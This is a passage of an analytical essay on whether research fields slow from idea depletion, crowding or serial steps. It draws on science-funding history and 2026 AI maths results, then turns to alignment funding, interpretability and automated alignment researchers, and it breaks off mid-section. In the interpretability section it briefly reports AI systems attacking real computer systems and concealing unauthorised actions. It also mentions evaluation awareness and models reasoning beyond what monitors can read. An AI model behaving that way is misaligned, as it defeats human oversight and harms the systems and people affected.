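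Scientists can also be wrong about which problems are ready to be solved. In 1984, soon after researchers had identified the virus that causes AIDS, the US health secretary hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing within about two years. Forty years later, after a great deal of spending, nobody had brought one to market. HIV mutates quickly and hides in the DNA of immune cells, which made it a far harder target than the COVID-19 virus. The cancer campaigners and the penicillin chemists made similar mistakes, though their failures are less well known than the success of the atomic bomb project.

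The NIH doubling suffers less from this bias. Congress gave the money to nearly all of biomedical research without waiting until a particular breakthrough was close, and the increase surprised the people who received it. The doubling is therefore probably a better guide to what a funder gets by enlarging a field in general. We can learn less from it about emergencies, because nobody directed the new money towards a single goal or accepted much waste for the sake of speed.

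Alignment does not fit either type well. Funders have a pressing goal, as the wartime government did, but researchers disagree about whether the field already has a method that only needs scaling up. Alignment more closely resembles penicillin fermentation if it has such a method, and the attempts to synthesise penicillin if it doesn't.

### Recovery and lasting decline

The strongest evidence of long-term gains comes from World War II. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) examined all OSRD-funded inventions and found that the agency's spending helped create clusters of technology companies across the United States. The increases in high-tech employment and new businesses lasted until at least the 1970s, and appear to have sustained themselves as firms and skilled people gathered in the same places. A study that ended in 1945 would have missed these gains. But military research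 spending stayed high during the Cold War, so these places never faced the sudden stop that biomedical scientists did.

Cancer research also became more productive after its funding surge, but only decades later, and partly because of better tools from the rest of biology. A delay that long would be too late for a funder with a five-year deadline. The COVID-19 programmes left behind factories and a proven technology that researchers can now try on other diseases. But not all of the funding lasted, and in August 2025 the US government cancelled nearly $500 million of messenger RNA vaccine projects.

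The NIH case looks most like lasting decline, at least for the people it trained. *Careers of an elite cohort of U.S. basic life science postdoctoral fellows* reports that the number of PhD faculty at medical schools rose by 48% between 1993 and 2004 and then fell slightly over the next two years. Garrison and Deschamps found in *NIH research funding and early career physician scientists* (2014) that the long decline in the number of physicians entering research paused while budgets were rising and then resumed.

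In the elite group, which began postdoctoral work between 1992 and 1994, more people ended up in industry than in tenured research posts at universities. Some of the training the doubling paid for may therefore have led later to company research, which counts of papers by academic scientists would miss.

Grants became harder to win because the budget stopped growing while the number of applicants kept rising. None of this shows that biomedicine was running out of ideas. The government would have had to keep funding the larger workforce to find out whether it would become more productive with time.

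## How research fields have slowed and revived

A funding surge lasts only a few years, which is too short to show whether a slow field has run out of ideas. Some fields stayed slow for a generation and then sped up, and the causes of those revivals are evidence about what had held them back.

### Too many papers to read

Publishing more papers may make it harder for a field to absorb any of them. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. For each subject and year, they used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally citations were spread among papers. The coefficient is 0 if every paper receives the same number of citations and close to 1 if one paper receives them all. They also checked how much the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changed over time.

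As fields grew, citations became more concentrated and the same papers remained the most cited. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received about 9% of citations when the field published 10,000 papers a year, and about 17% when it published 100,000. New papers in large fields rarely became highly cited, and the few that did gained citations quickly rather than gradually. Chu and Evans conclude that such fields may be stuck with their existing classics.

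Their explanation is a shortage of attention. Someone who reads 200 papers a year can follow much of a field that publishes 500, but almost nothing of one that publishes 50,000. Readers and reviewers then rely on the works everybody knows, and authors present their own work as an extension of those. This is a form of crowding, because each additional paper makes the others harder to notice. It doesn't fade once newcomers settle in, unlike the disruption caused by hiring quickly.

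But the figures are also consistent with a young field trying many directions until it finds a productive one, then growing because that approach works. In that case, its classics would have caused the growth, and heavy citation of them would be a sign of health. Chu and Evans acknowledge in a supplement to the paper that they can't rule this out.

Some new work spreads quickly even in a crowded field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, cites tools that a small laboratory can test for itself, such as deep learning and the gene-editing method CRISPR. According to the post, new theories spread less easily because scientists' careers depend more on social dynamics than on insight.

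### The dispute over "disruptive" papers

A second large study suggests that science as a whole has become less likely to change direction. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers, and 3.9 million patents as well. They used a score that depends on whether later authors cite a paper alone or together with the earlier work it drew on:

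score = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors stop citing them and the score approaches 1. If it strengthens them, later authors cite the paper and its predecessors together and the score approaches −1. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.62. An important paper can also have a low score. A 1965 paper by Kohn and Sham scores −0.22, though it helped Kohn win a Nobel Prize for methods of calculating the behaviour of electrons.

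Park and colleagues found that papers' average disruptiveness score, based on citations in the first five years after publication, fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad area of science. But Science Media Centre Spain (2023) pointed out that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed roughly constant, because scientists were publishing many more papers in total. Park told AFP (2023) that people are not "getting any less innovative as a species".

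A constant number of breakthroughs from a growing workforce fits both depletion and crowding.

Part of the decline may be an error. In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, since B and R must both be zero. Databases often lack the reference lists of older papers. Suppose 30% of the papers from 1945 have no recorded references, compared with 2% of those from 2010, and every other paper scores 0.05. The average would fall from 0.34 to 0.07 without any change in science. Holst and colleagues found that most of the decline disappeared when they removed papers with no recorded references. Park and colleagues replied that a substantial decline remains after they adjust for the missing lists.

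Other critics note that reference lists have grown longer. If a paper has 40 references instead of 15, a later author is more likely to cite at least one of them, which also lowers the paper's score. Park and colleagues also found, without using citations, that the variety of words in papers and patents has fallen. But variety is hard to compare across periods, because authors repeat more words as the total amount of text grows. The size of the decline is therefore uncertain, and measuring it exactly would not identify its cause.

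### After a leading scientist dies

Scientists' sudden deaths are more informative than trends, because they don't change how many good ideas remain in a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compares the specialities of 452 eminent life scientists who died before the end of their careers with similar specialities whose leaders were still alive.

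The scientists' former collaborators published far fewer papers in the speciality afterwards. In their working paper, Azoulay and colleagues found that everyone else published 8.6% more on average. Many of the additional papers came from people who had not worked in the speciality before. In the 2019 version, Azoulay and colleagues found that these papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

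It seems likely that good ideas existed in these specialities and that outsiders had been reluctant to compete with an established leader. If the ideas had run out, newcomers would have had little reason to enter and little success when they did. Azoulay and colleagues found that outsiders mostly entered specialities that were less hostile to unfamiliar ideas, so a leader's surviving allies could still keep newcomers out.

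The total gain to science may be smaller than the gain to the speciality, because newcomers stop working on something else when they move in. The 8.6% increase is also modest, so much of the slow progress could still be due to the difficulty of the subject. But the result bears on Soares's view that some conceptual progress must wait for a new generation. In these specialities, part of the delay ended when one person died, so it can't all have come from the time people need to understand a hard subject.

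### Discoveries that several people make at once

In 1922 the social scientists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both worked out natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later studied 264 such cases, 179 of them with two discoverers and 51 with three. He thought such lists understate how common duplication is, because researchers who learn that a rival has succeeded often drop the work without publishing it.

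Duplication is expected in a crowded field, but the timing of many of these discoveries also suggests serial steps. Dutch spectacle makers were producing telescopes by 1608, and within about three years Thomas Harriot, Johannes Fabricius, Galileo and Christoph Scheiner had all used one to observe sunspots. Doubling the number of astronomers in 1600, before telescopes were available, would not have brought those observations forward, and doubling it in 1611 would mostly have produced more duplicates.

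An illustration by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price helps show how the two causes are connected. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded people each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. By chance, several people reach for some of the apples and nobody reaches for 368 of them, so the group picks 632. The apples can stand for problems that researchers could solve this year, with each researcher choosing one at random.

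| Problems within reach | Solved by 1,000 researchers | Solved by 2,000 researchers | Gain from doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 632 | 865 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 952 | 1,813 | 90% |

Between these two staff sizes, the first field behaves as if λ were about 0.45, and the second as if it were about 0.93. The researchers in both are equally skilled and equally disorganised. The first field is more crowded only because fewer problems are within reach, possibly because the rest depend on a result or an instrument that doesn't exist yet. A field waiting for a serial step will therefore look crowded. If the missing instrument arrives and opens up 9,000 more problems, the crowding nearly disappears with no change in staff.

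In the first field, better coordination could raise output from 632 to at most 1,000. If a manager assigned each problem to a different person, no problems would be left for the second thousand researchers.

Dates can help separate the causes. Astronomers found sunspots soon after the telescope appeared, so they had probably lacked the telescope. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but hardly anyone took them up until 1900, when several botanists reported the same patterns. Others could have repeated his pea experiments in 1870. Biologists may have needed to know about chromosomes to see why the laws mattered, but part of the 34-year delay probably came from neglect.

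### What revived neural networks

Researchers have largely given up twice on neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced an early version in 1958, to great excitement. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks, with a single layer of adjustable connections, can't learn some easy rules, such as detecting when exactly one of two switches is on. Networks with more layers can learn them, but few people knew how to train such networks, and most funding went elsewhere.

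Backpropagation, the training method that solved this problem, is another multiple discovery. It works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts each one accordingly. Seppo Linnainmaa described the underlying calculation in 1970, Paul Werbos proposed using it for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986. By the late 1990s, banks were using neural networks to read handwritten cheques. Neural networks then lost favour again to methods that were easier to analyse and worked at least as well on the small datasets of the time.

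The second revival came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in a contest to identify objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The network's basic design went back to the 1980s, and it was trained with backpropagation. The data and hardware had changed. The network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, which Fei-Fei Li's team had collected from the web, and it ran on two graphics chips developed for video games.

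The team also used some newer techniques that made large networks easier to train, but computing power seems to have mattered more. Two years earlier, Dan Cireşan and colleagues had set a record for recognising handwritten digits with little more than ordinary backpropagation on a graphics chip.

To get this result in 1995, a funder would have had to pay for both the computing and the data, in support of a method that most experts considered unpromising. Training the 2012 network took roughly 500,000 trillion calculations. The fastest computer of 1995 managed about 170 billion a second, so a single training run was possible in principle, but would have taken about five weeks even at full efficiency. Researchers also need many failed runs before a successful one. And nobody had a million labelled photographs, or a web with enough pictures to collect them from.

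The field therefore revived mostly because of technology developed outside it. Time helped only because people who played video games were paying for faster chips and other people were putting photographs online. A small group of researchers also helped because they had kept working on neural networks and could use the new chips soon after they became available. The number of researchers did not grow much until after the breakthrough. An economist who measured results per researcher in 2005 might well have concluded that the field was exhausted.

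### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematicians have long lists of problems that had gone unsolved for decades, so they could see clearly when AI began to solve them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's results on 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) judged in *Open No More* that theoretical computer science had progressed more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

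One of the results was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding solutions even slightly better than those of a standard method is as hard as the hardest problems in a large class called NP. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Another result, on a basic method for analysing signals, broke a speed barrier that had stood since the 1960s.

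Later that month, AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi had introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions that each involve three variables. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ choices to try. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for the problem needs time of at least 2^(cn), for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the running time of OpenAI's algorithm has an exponent proportional to n · log log n / √(log n). That exponent shrinks relative to n as n grows, so it eventually falls below cn for any c. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm only tries every possibility on any input that could fit in a computer, so the result has no practical use.

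The ideas in these areas had not run out, and the proofs show little sign of depending on a recent discovery. Within days of the refutation, other researchers posted simpler versions. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass produced an 18-page version that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were their own, though they used ChatGPT extensively. People could probably have found a short elementary proof long before 2026, although finding one is much easier after learning that the hypothesis is false.

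The colouring of the plane is a similar case. The problem is to find how many colours it takes to paint an infinite sheet so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that the answer was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four with an arrangement of 1,581 points, and OpenAI's model has now ruled out five. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, expected a cleverer search for a larger arrangement, but the model used a different approach, based on colourings whose regions have well-defined areas in a certain weak sense. Kenneth Falconer had published on a stricter version of such colourings in 1981, so a promising idea had been in the literature for 45 years when searching had reached its limit.

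Slow progress had misled experts about what was possible. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, includes a draft from about 2024 that gives reasons for thinking two well-known problems had no faster algorithms. The first reason is that many people had looked for one, though the draft adds that this isn't mathematical evidence. AI later found faster algorithms for both problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in January 2026 he still thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away.

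The successes are a selected group, however. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that it produced results on 9% of them and fully solved about 6%. The rest may need ideas that nobody has had. Fortnow thinks this is true of P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field. Gasarch wonders what will happen if AI depletes the field within ten years by proving everything that known techniques can prove.

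The results of 2026 are also consistent with depletion, because AI may have made expensive ideas affordable by lowering the cost of research. Leech and colleagues estimate the computing cost of each result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. A better test would be to give the same model the unsolved problems repeatedly. If successes soon became rare and costly, that would mean the model had solved the easy problems in the first round.

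The results are harder to reconcile with a long minimum time. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of its own refutation on 16 October, with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or pieces of words. At 100 tokens a second, a single copy could write that much in 39 hours. Any reasoning steps that had to happen in sequence fitted into that amount of writing, yet people had not found them in 27 years. The model could draw on decades of published mathematics, however, and its makers had to build it first. For mathematicians, AI was a technology from outside the field, as graphics chips had been for neural network researchers.

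The October results mostly did not require a large team. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, most of them came from one agent that received one prompt. But once two companies were working on the same problems, they duplicated each other's work. Anthropic and OpenAI independently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. On 23 November, both released proofs of a 1970s conjecture that one algebraic formula, the permanent, is much harder to compute than a similar one, the determinant. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that Anthropic's proof came first and has a slightly stronger bound. OpenAI's proof may contain useful ideas, but it settled nothing that Anthropic's had left open.

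Mathematics has an advantage over most fields because a computer can check a proof. Programs such as Lean verify every step once someone has written the proof in a formal language. In November 2026, Anthropic's models proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean code for the proof is 17.4 million lines long. A person reading one line a second without stopping would need more than six months to finish it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about, as Szeider did for OpenAI's refutation.

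Machine checking also makes research easier to divide. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) explains that mathematicians can split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and reassemble them, confident that every piece is correct. A proof checker is therefore a parallelization technology in Trammell's sense. Alignment researchers have no equally reliable way to check most of their results.

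Spreading the new ideas will take longer than checking them. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do "all sorts of new things" once they understood the 372 papers, but many of the papers are very hard to read. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them.

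## What the record of alignment research shows

Funding for alignment research is growing much faster than the NIH budget did when it doubled over five years. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been the field's main private funder. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

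### Money promised and money spent

Much of this money will reach researchers over several years, and some may never reach them. The largest grant goes to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

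| Recipient | Amount announced | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | $108 million base, the rest conditional |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | Two years |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Three years, for studying AI trends rather than alignment itself |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians | $10 million | Initial grant |
| UK Alignment Project | £27 million | 60 grants so far, with another round to come |

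Redwood Research develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Its new grant averages about $35 million a year, over three times what the same funder gave it in 2022.

The UK Alignment Project, which AISI runs, started in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million by early 2026. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million ($7.5 million) allowed the project to fund more of the good proposals that its reviewers had already approved, so some good proposals did lack money at that point.

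Alignment research can receive far less support than funders and companies promise. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022. A 2026 dataset on the history of AI safety traces only $18.7 million in named AI safety grants from the fund before FTX collapsed that November, though a broader estimate is $32 million. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power over four years to a new team working on aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team ten months later.

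Even past spending is uncertain. For 2024, Coefficient Giving's grants database lists about $28 million for technical safety research, but the organisation has elsewhere said about $50 million. The $168 million figure also covers security and field-building. An economist could therefore find a large or small rise in research effort, depending on which of these figures they compared with 2026.

### How many more researchers the money has bought

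No reliable count of alignment researchers exists. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, estimates that among five large AI companies, safety teams make up under 5% of staff at the company with the largest share and under 1% at the one with the smallest. It also estimates that over 500 people "in some sense" work on adjusting the behaviour of current models through training, and that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

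The review lists 18 pieces of work under each of those two headings. Dividing output by staff would make the unlearning researchers at least ten times as productive as those under the other heading, which is absurd, because companies put most of their training work into products and publish little of it. The measure of research productivity that Bloom and colleagues used for corn and computer chips therefore can't be applied to alignment.

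Much of the new money can't have added researchers yet. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time staff in two years, but its founding team came from AISI's alignment team and Timaeus, a small research group. The founders may get more done with better funding, but AISI and Timaeus have lost them. Coefficient Giving also encourages organisations to pay higher salaries to compete for the best people. Part of the new money will go to people who would have done the research anyway, as in the government programmes Goolsbee studied. By contrast, a lab can buy more computing power in weeks.

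Calendar time is part of Coefficient Giving's reasoning. Its president, Emily Oehlsen, argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. She also expects a wave of new donors and wants the field to be large enough to use their money well. If she is right, part of the return on the 2026 grants will come from making later grants more productive, so the results of 2027 will understate that return.

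### Two surveys of the field

If alignment is short of ideas, researchers should be abandoning directions that have stopped producing results, and the quality of new work should be falling. If the field is too crowded, there should be duplicated papers and too few supervisors. If the main obstacle is that each step depends on the one before, whole research programmes should be waiting for one unfinished result.

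The 2026 dataset and Arb Research's review allow a rough check. The dataset's compiler recorded 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as grants, papers and the founding of organisations, and sorted them into 18 research directions. Each event has a primary source, but the number of events partly reflects how hard the compiler looked, and the compiler looked much harder at recent years. The compiler also used keyword searches to count papers, but broader search terms inflate the counts for individual directions.

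Arb Research processed every preprint on alignment they could find, all the posts on a specialist forum and a year of Twitter. They spent only about two hours on each entry and weren't specialists in most of the subjects. They left out policy, misuse and anything private, and they admit they mostly missed early work that is hard to explain. The two sources overlap, because the dataset's compiler took the research milestones for 2024 and 2025 from Arb Research's reviews.

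### Signs of depletion

The number of AI safety papers rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, counting each paper once. The field has therefore not run out of things to publish, but the quality of its papers may have fallen, since neither survey grades them.

Several research directions have gone quiet, for different reasons. Reward modelling, or training an AI to predict what people prefer, has no separate event in the dataset after 2017. It disappeared from lists of safety research because it worked well enough to be widely adopted as part of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies now use to train their chatbots. Scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, lost its largest team when OpenAI's group broke up after its leaders left.

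Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers, looks more like a field running out of ideas. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, concluded in 2020 that its main research programme of the previous few years had largely failed, which suggests a shortage of promising ideas. In 2024 it turned from technical research to policy and public communication because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, which suggests a shortage of calendar time.

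So a list of abandoned research directions is poor evidence that the field is running out of ideas unless it explains why each one was abandoned. The dataset's compiler warns that the explanations in it are interpretations.

### Signs of crowding

Arb Research's review contains at least one plain case of overlap. In 2025, two groups published papers called "Inoculation Prompting", about telling a model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave afterwards. A third paper presented a close variant. Some of this overlap is useful, because a method that works for two groups is more trustworthy. Nobody has counted how often groups overlap like this, or whether it has become more common as the field has grown.

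The shortage of experienced people is better documented. Coefficient Giving says that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff's time is the main limit on its impact. One of its recruitment posts, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says that when the organization hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year.

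Some newcomers struggle to find work in the field. Garg spent months applying for research assistant jobs in AI safety, mostly without success, before collecting the projects offered by four training programmes in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*. One applicant's experience is weak evidence, but a shortage of people who can supervise could explain why funders have unfilled projects while applicants lack work. If so, a larger budget would do little until more people had gained enough experience to supervise.

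Researchers at AI companies also say they have plenty to work on. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that their group at Anthropic has "far more exciting research directions than researchers to work on them". They point out that working on well-defined problems leaves researchers less time for vaguer, riskier work that needs human judgement.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of idea depletion, in which researchers have nothing worth trying. It is weaker evidence about the depletion exponent, β, because researchers can have more ideas than they could ever test and still discover less each year. The evidence may also be biased, because Wen and colleagues were introducing AI agents designed to relieve a shortage of researchers, and because people who had run out of ideas would probably have left the field.

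OpenAI's case for funding outside researchers, by contrast, suggests a shortage of ideas. OpenAI argues that progress may depend on fundamental breakthroughs and that independent teams should explore ideas that would matter if today's main methods stop working. Christiano's view that no current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence is also consistent with a shortage. The field may lack the idea it most needs even if it has many useful projects.

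### Signs of serial steps

Wen and colleagues describe the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only a less capable model's judgements, much as people might one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. They argue that a general solution would let automated researchers make progress on problems that can't be scored automatically. Until someone finds one, more copies of those researchers would help mainly with problems that can be scored this way, and someone would first have to design the scoring.

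Smaller chains of dependent work are easy to find. In 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which identifies concepts a model is representing partway through its calculations. Others then developed the R-lens, which is more accurate in a model's early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, combined that improvement with their own in the "J++ lens". Each later tool depended on the work before it, but all three appeared within the first ten months of the year.

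That is far from the 25-year steps in Soares's toy model. But surveys of published work mostly find completed chains of research. A theorist four years into a difficult problem may have published nothing, and Arb Research says its review mostly misses such work. The surveys therefore can't show whether very long steps exist or how long they are.

### Interpretability's return to the neuron

Interpretability is the clearest recent case of researchers changing their minds. Each unit in a neural network, called a neuron, activates in response to some inputs and affects the rest of the calculation. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could interpret a network fairly directly. But early studies found neurons that seemed to mix unrelated concepts. The most famous one, in an image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

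The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with fewer neurons than concepts uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. If that was right, studying neurons one at a time would mostly fail. Many researchers instead trained a second network, often a "sparse autoencoder", to separate the concepts, and studied that network. Results from 2023 seemed to justify this approach. In one small language model, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it, and a project at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of neurons.

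In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders had performed poorly on practical tasks and gave them lower priority. That December, Smith and colleagues announced that over the previous year the team had moved away from its broader goal of reverse-engineering networks. An observer could reasonably have concluded that the good ideas were running out.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original example of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that nothing later in the network used that combination, and he knows of no other published example that fits the pattern. From a first check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons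 have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on what counts as one job.

His colleagues followed with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that neurons are sparse, meaning that few matter at any moment, and that short descriptions can predict their behaviour.

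Two weeks later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar view by a different method. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to seemingly unrelated texts about the Gospel of John and a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, and in both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

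The reversal is only partial. In tests on safety tasks, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Scale is also a problem. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. The largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 20 times as many for each word or word fragment as the smallest, so a person has far more neurons to follow, even if every one makes sense.

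A simple approach was still productive, but most of the field had left it alone because of a few famous results, so a depletion of ideas explains this history badly. Chu and Evans's account of fields stuck on their classic papers fits better, as does Soares's suspicion that technical fields build on subtly wrong concepts. Soares expected correcting such concepts to take a new generation of researchers, but this correction took about six years and came from one of the people who had made the original mistake.

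Anthropic's main interpretability team was meanwhile moving towards more immediate safety work. Lindsey says one reason is the growing need for investigations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Fully explaining how a network works has also proved difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text, which gave investigators useful information without a full explanation of the network.

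### Do new ideas come from new models?

Cammarata credits the change to better tools and modern models. If new ideas come mainly from newer models, alignment research will regain its productivity because AI advances and not just because years pass, so halting AI progress would delay the recovery.

The neuron research supports this less than it seems to. Cammarata retrained the old image model on the same data and at the same size, but with later design improvements. The share of neurons in the last layer that made sense rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Someone could probably have tried the retraining years earlier. Shone and Dunlap found their "John" neuron in 2026 by applying a new method, the J-lens, to a Llama model that Meta had released in July 2024.

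Newer AI did help with the research. In their tests on safety tasks, Shone and Dunlap sometimes had a Claude agent choose which neurons to study. Cammarata recommends using large numbers of AI agents to run experiments on neurons. Better models can therefore revive a field by assisting with research, even when nobody needs to study the models themselves. To separate this effect from the effect of having better models to study, someone could apply 2026 methods to the small language model from 2023. If its neurons now make sense too, the field had lacked the right tools.

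Training from human feedback depended more heavily on new models. Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2017, using simulated robots and video games. The method became central to AI only after companies had language models good enough to be useful assistants. The dataset includes 25 papers on the subject from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025, though broader search terms account for some of the increase. More work in 2018 might have improved the method, but nobody could yet have tested it on a capable chatbot.

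Monitoring written reasoning requires models that reason at length before they answer, so this research could hardly have begun before such models existed. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI jointly called on developers to preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. But the newest models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the progress that made the research possible has started to make its results less useful. The standard research equation leaves out this effect because knowledge in it never goes out of date.

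New models also change what researchers think is worth doing. In a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, said that Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 had influenced his team's change of direction. That work concerned evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. This gives researchers a new subject to study because it creates a new way for safety tests to fail. Counting such discoveries as results would make alignment research look most productive when its problems are increasing.

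Theoretical alignment research doesn't require new models to study. Resolution's founders say they can automate part of it now because the best AI systems have only recently become able to make real theoretical progress. If AI development stopped tomorrow, they could keep using those systems but would miss out on any better ones that might have followed.

Research on weak-to-strong supervision is a partial exception to the dependence on new frontier models. Wen and colleagues used two small models, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, because they wanted a large gap in ability and quick experiments. The gap matters more than how advanced either model is, so researchers could continue such work for years without a new frontier model. However, they couldn't be sure that a method would work on one.

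If new models stopped arriving, how soon alignment research slowed would depend on how much researchers could still learn from existing ones. Suppose each year's new models open up 40 worthwhile projects and the field can finish 25. After four years, 60 projects are waiting. If new models then stop arriving, researchers have enough work for nearly two and a half years. If a funding surge doubles the number they can finish to 50 a year, the same backlog lasts a little over one year. If the field had been finishing all 40 projects each year, it would have no backlog and would slow immediately.

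The statements from Anthropic's researchers and Coefficient Giving suggest a backlog exists today, though neither gives its size. A halt would probably do little harm to alignment research at first. It would also preserve the value of methods that newer models are weakening, such as reading a model's written reasoning.

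## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

One way to work through a backlog of alignment projects is to give some to automated alignment researchers, AI agents that propose, run and analyse experiments with little human input. Anthropic published two studies of such agents in 2026. The agents look like a good opportunity to measure crowding, because a company can start nine or ninety of them at once, all with the same ability and training.

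### Nine agents on one problem

In April, Wen and colleagues set agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision. A strong model had to learn to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, using training examples labelled by a weak model that made many mistakes. The agents had to find a way for the strong model to learn from these labels without copying the errors.

Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

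(trained model's score − weak teacher's score) / (best score − weak teacher's score)

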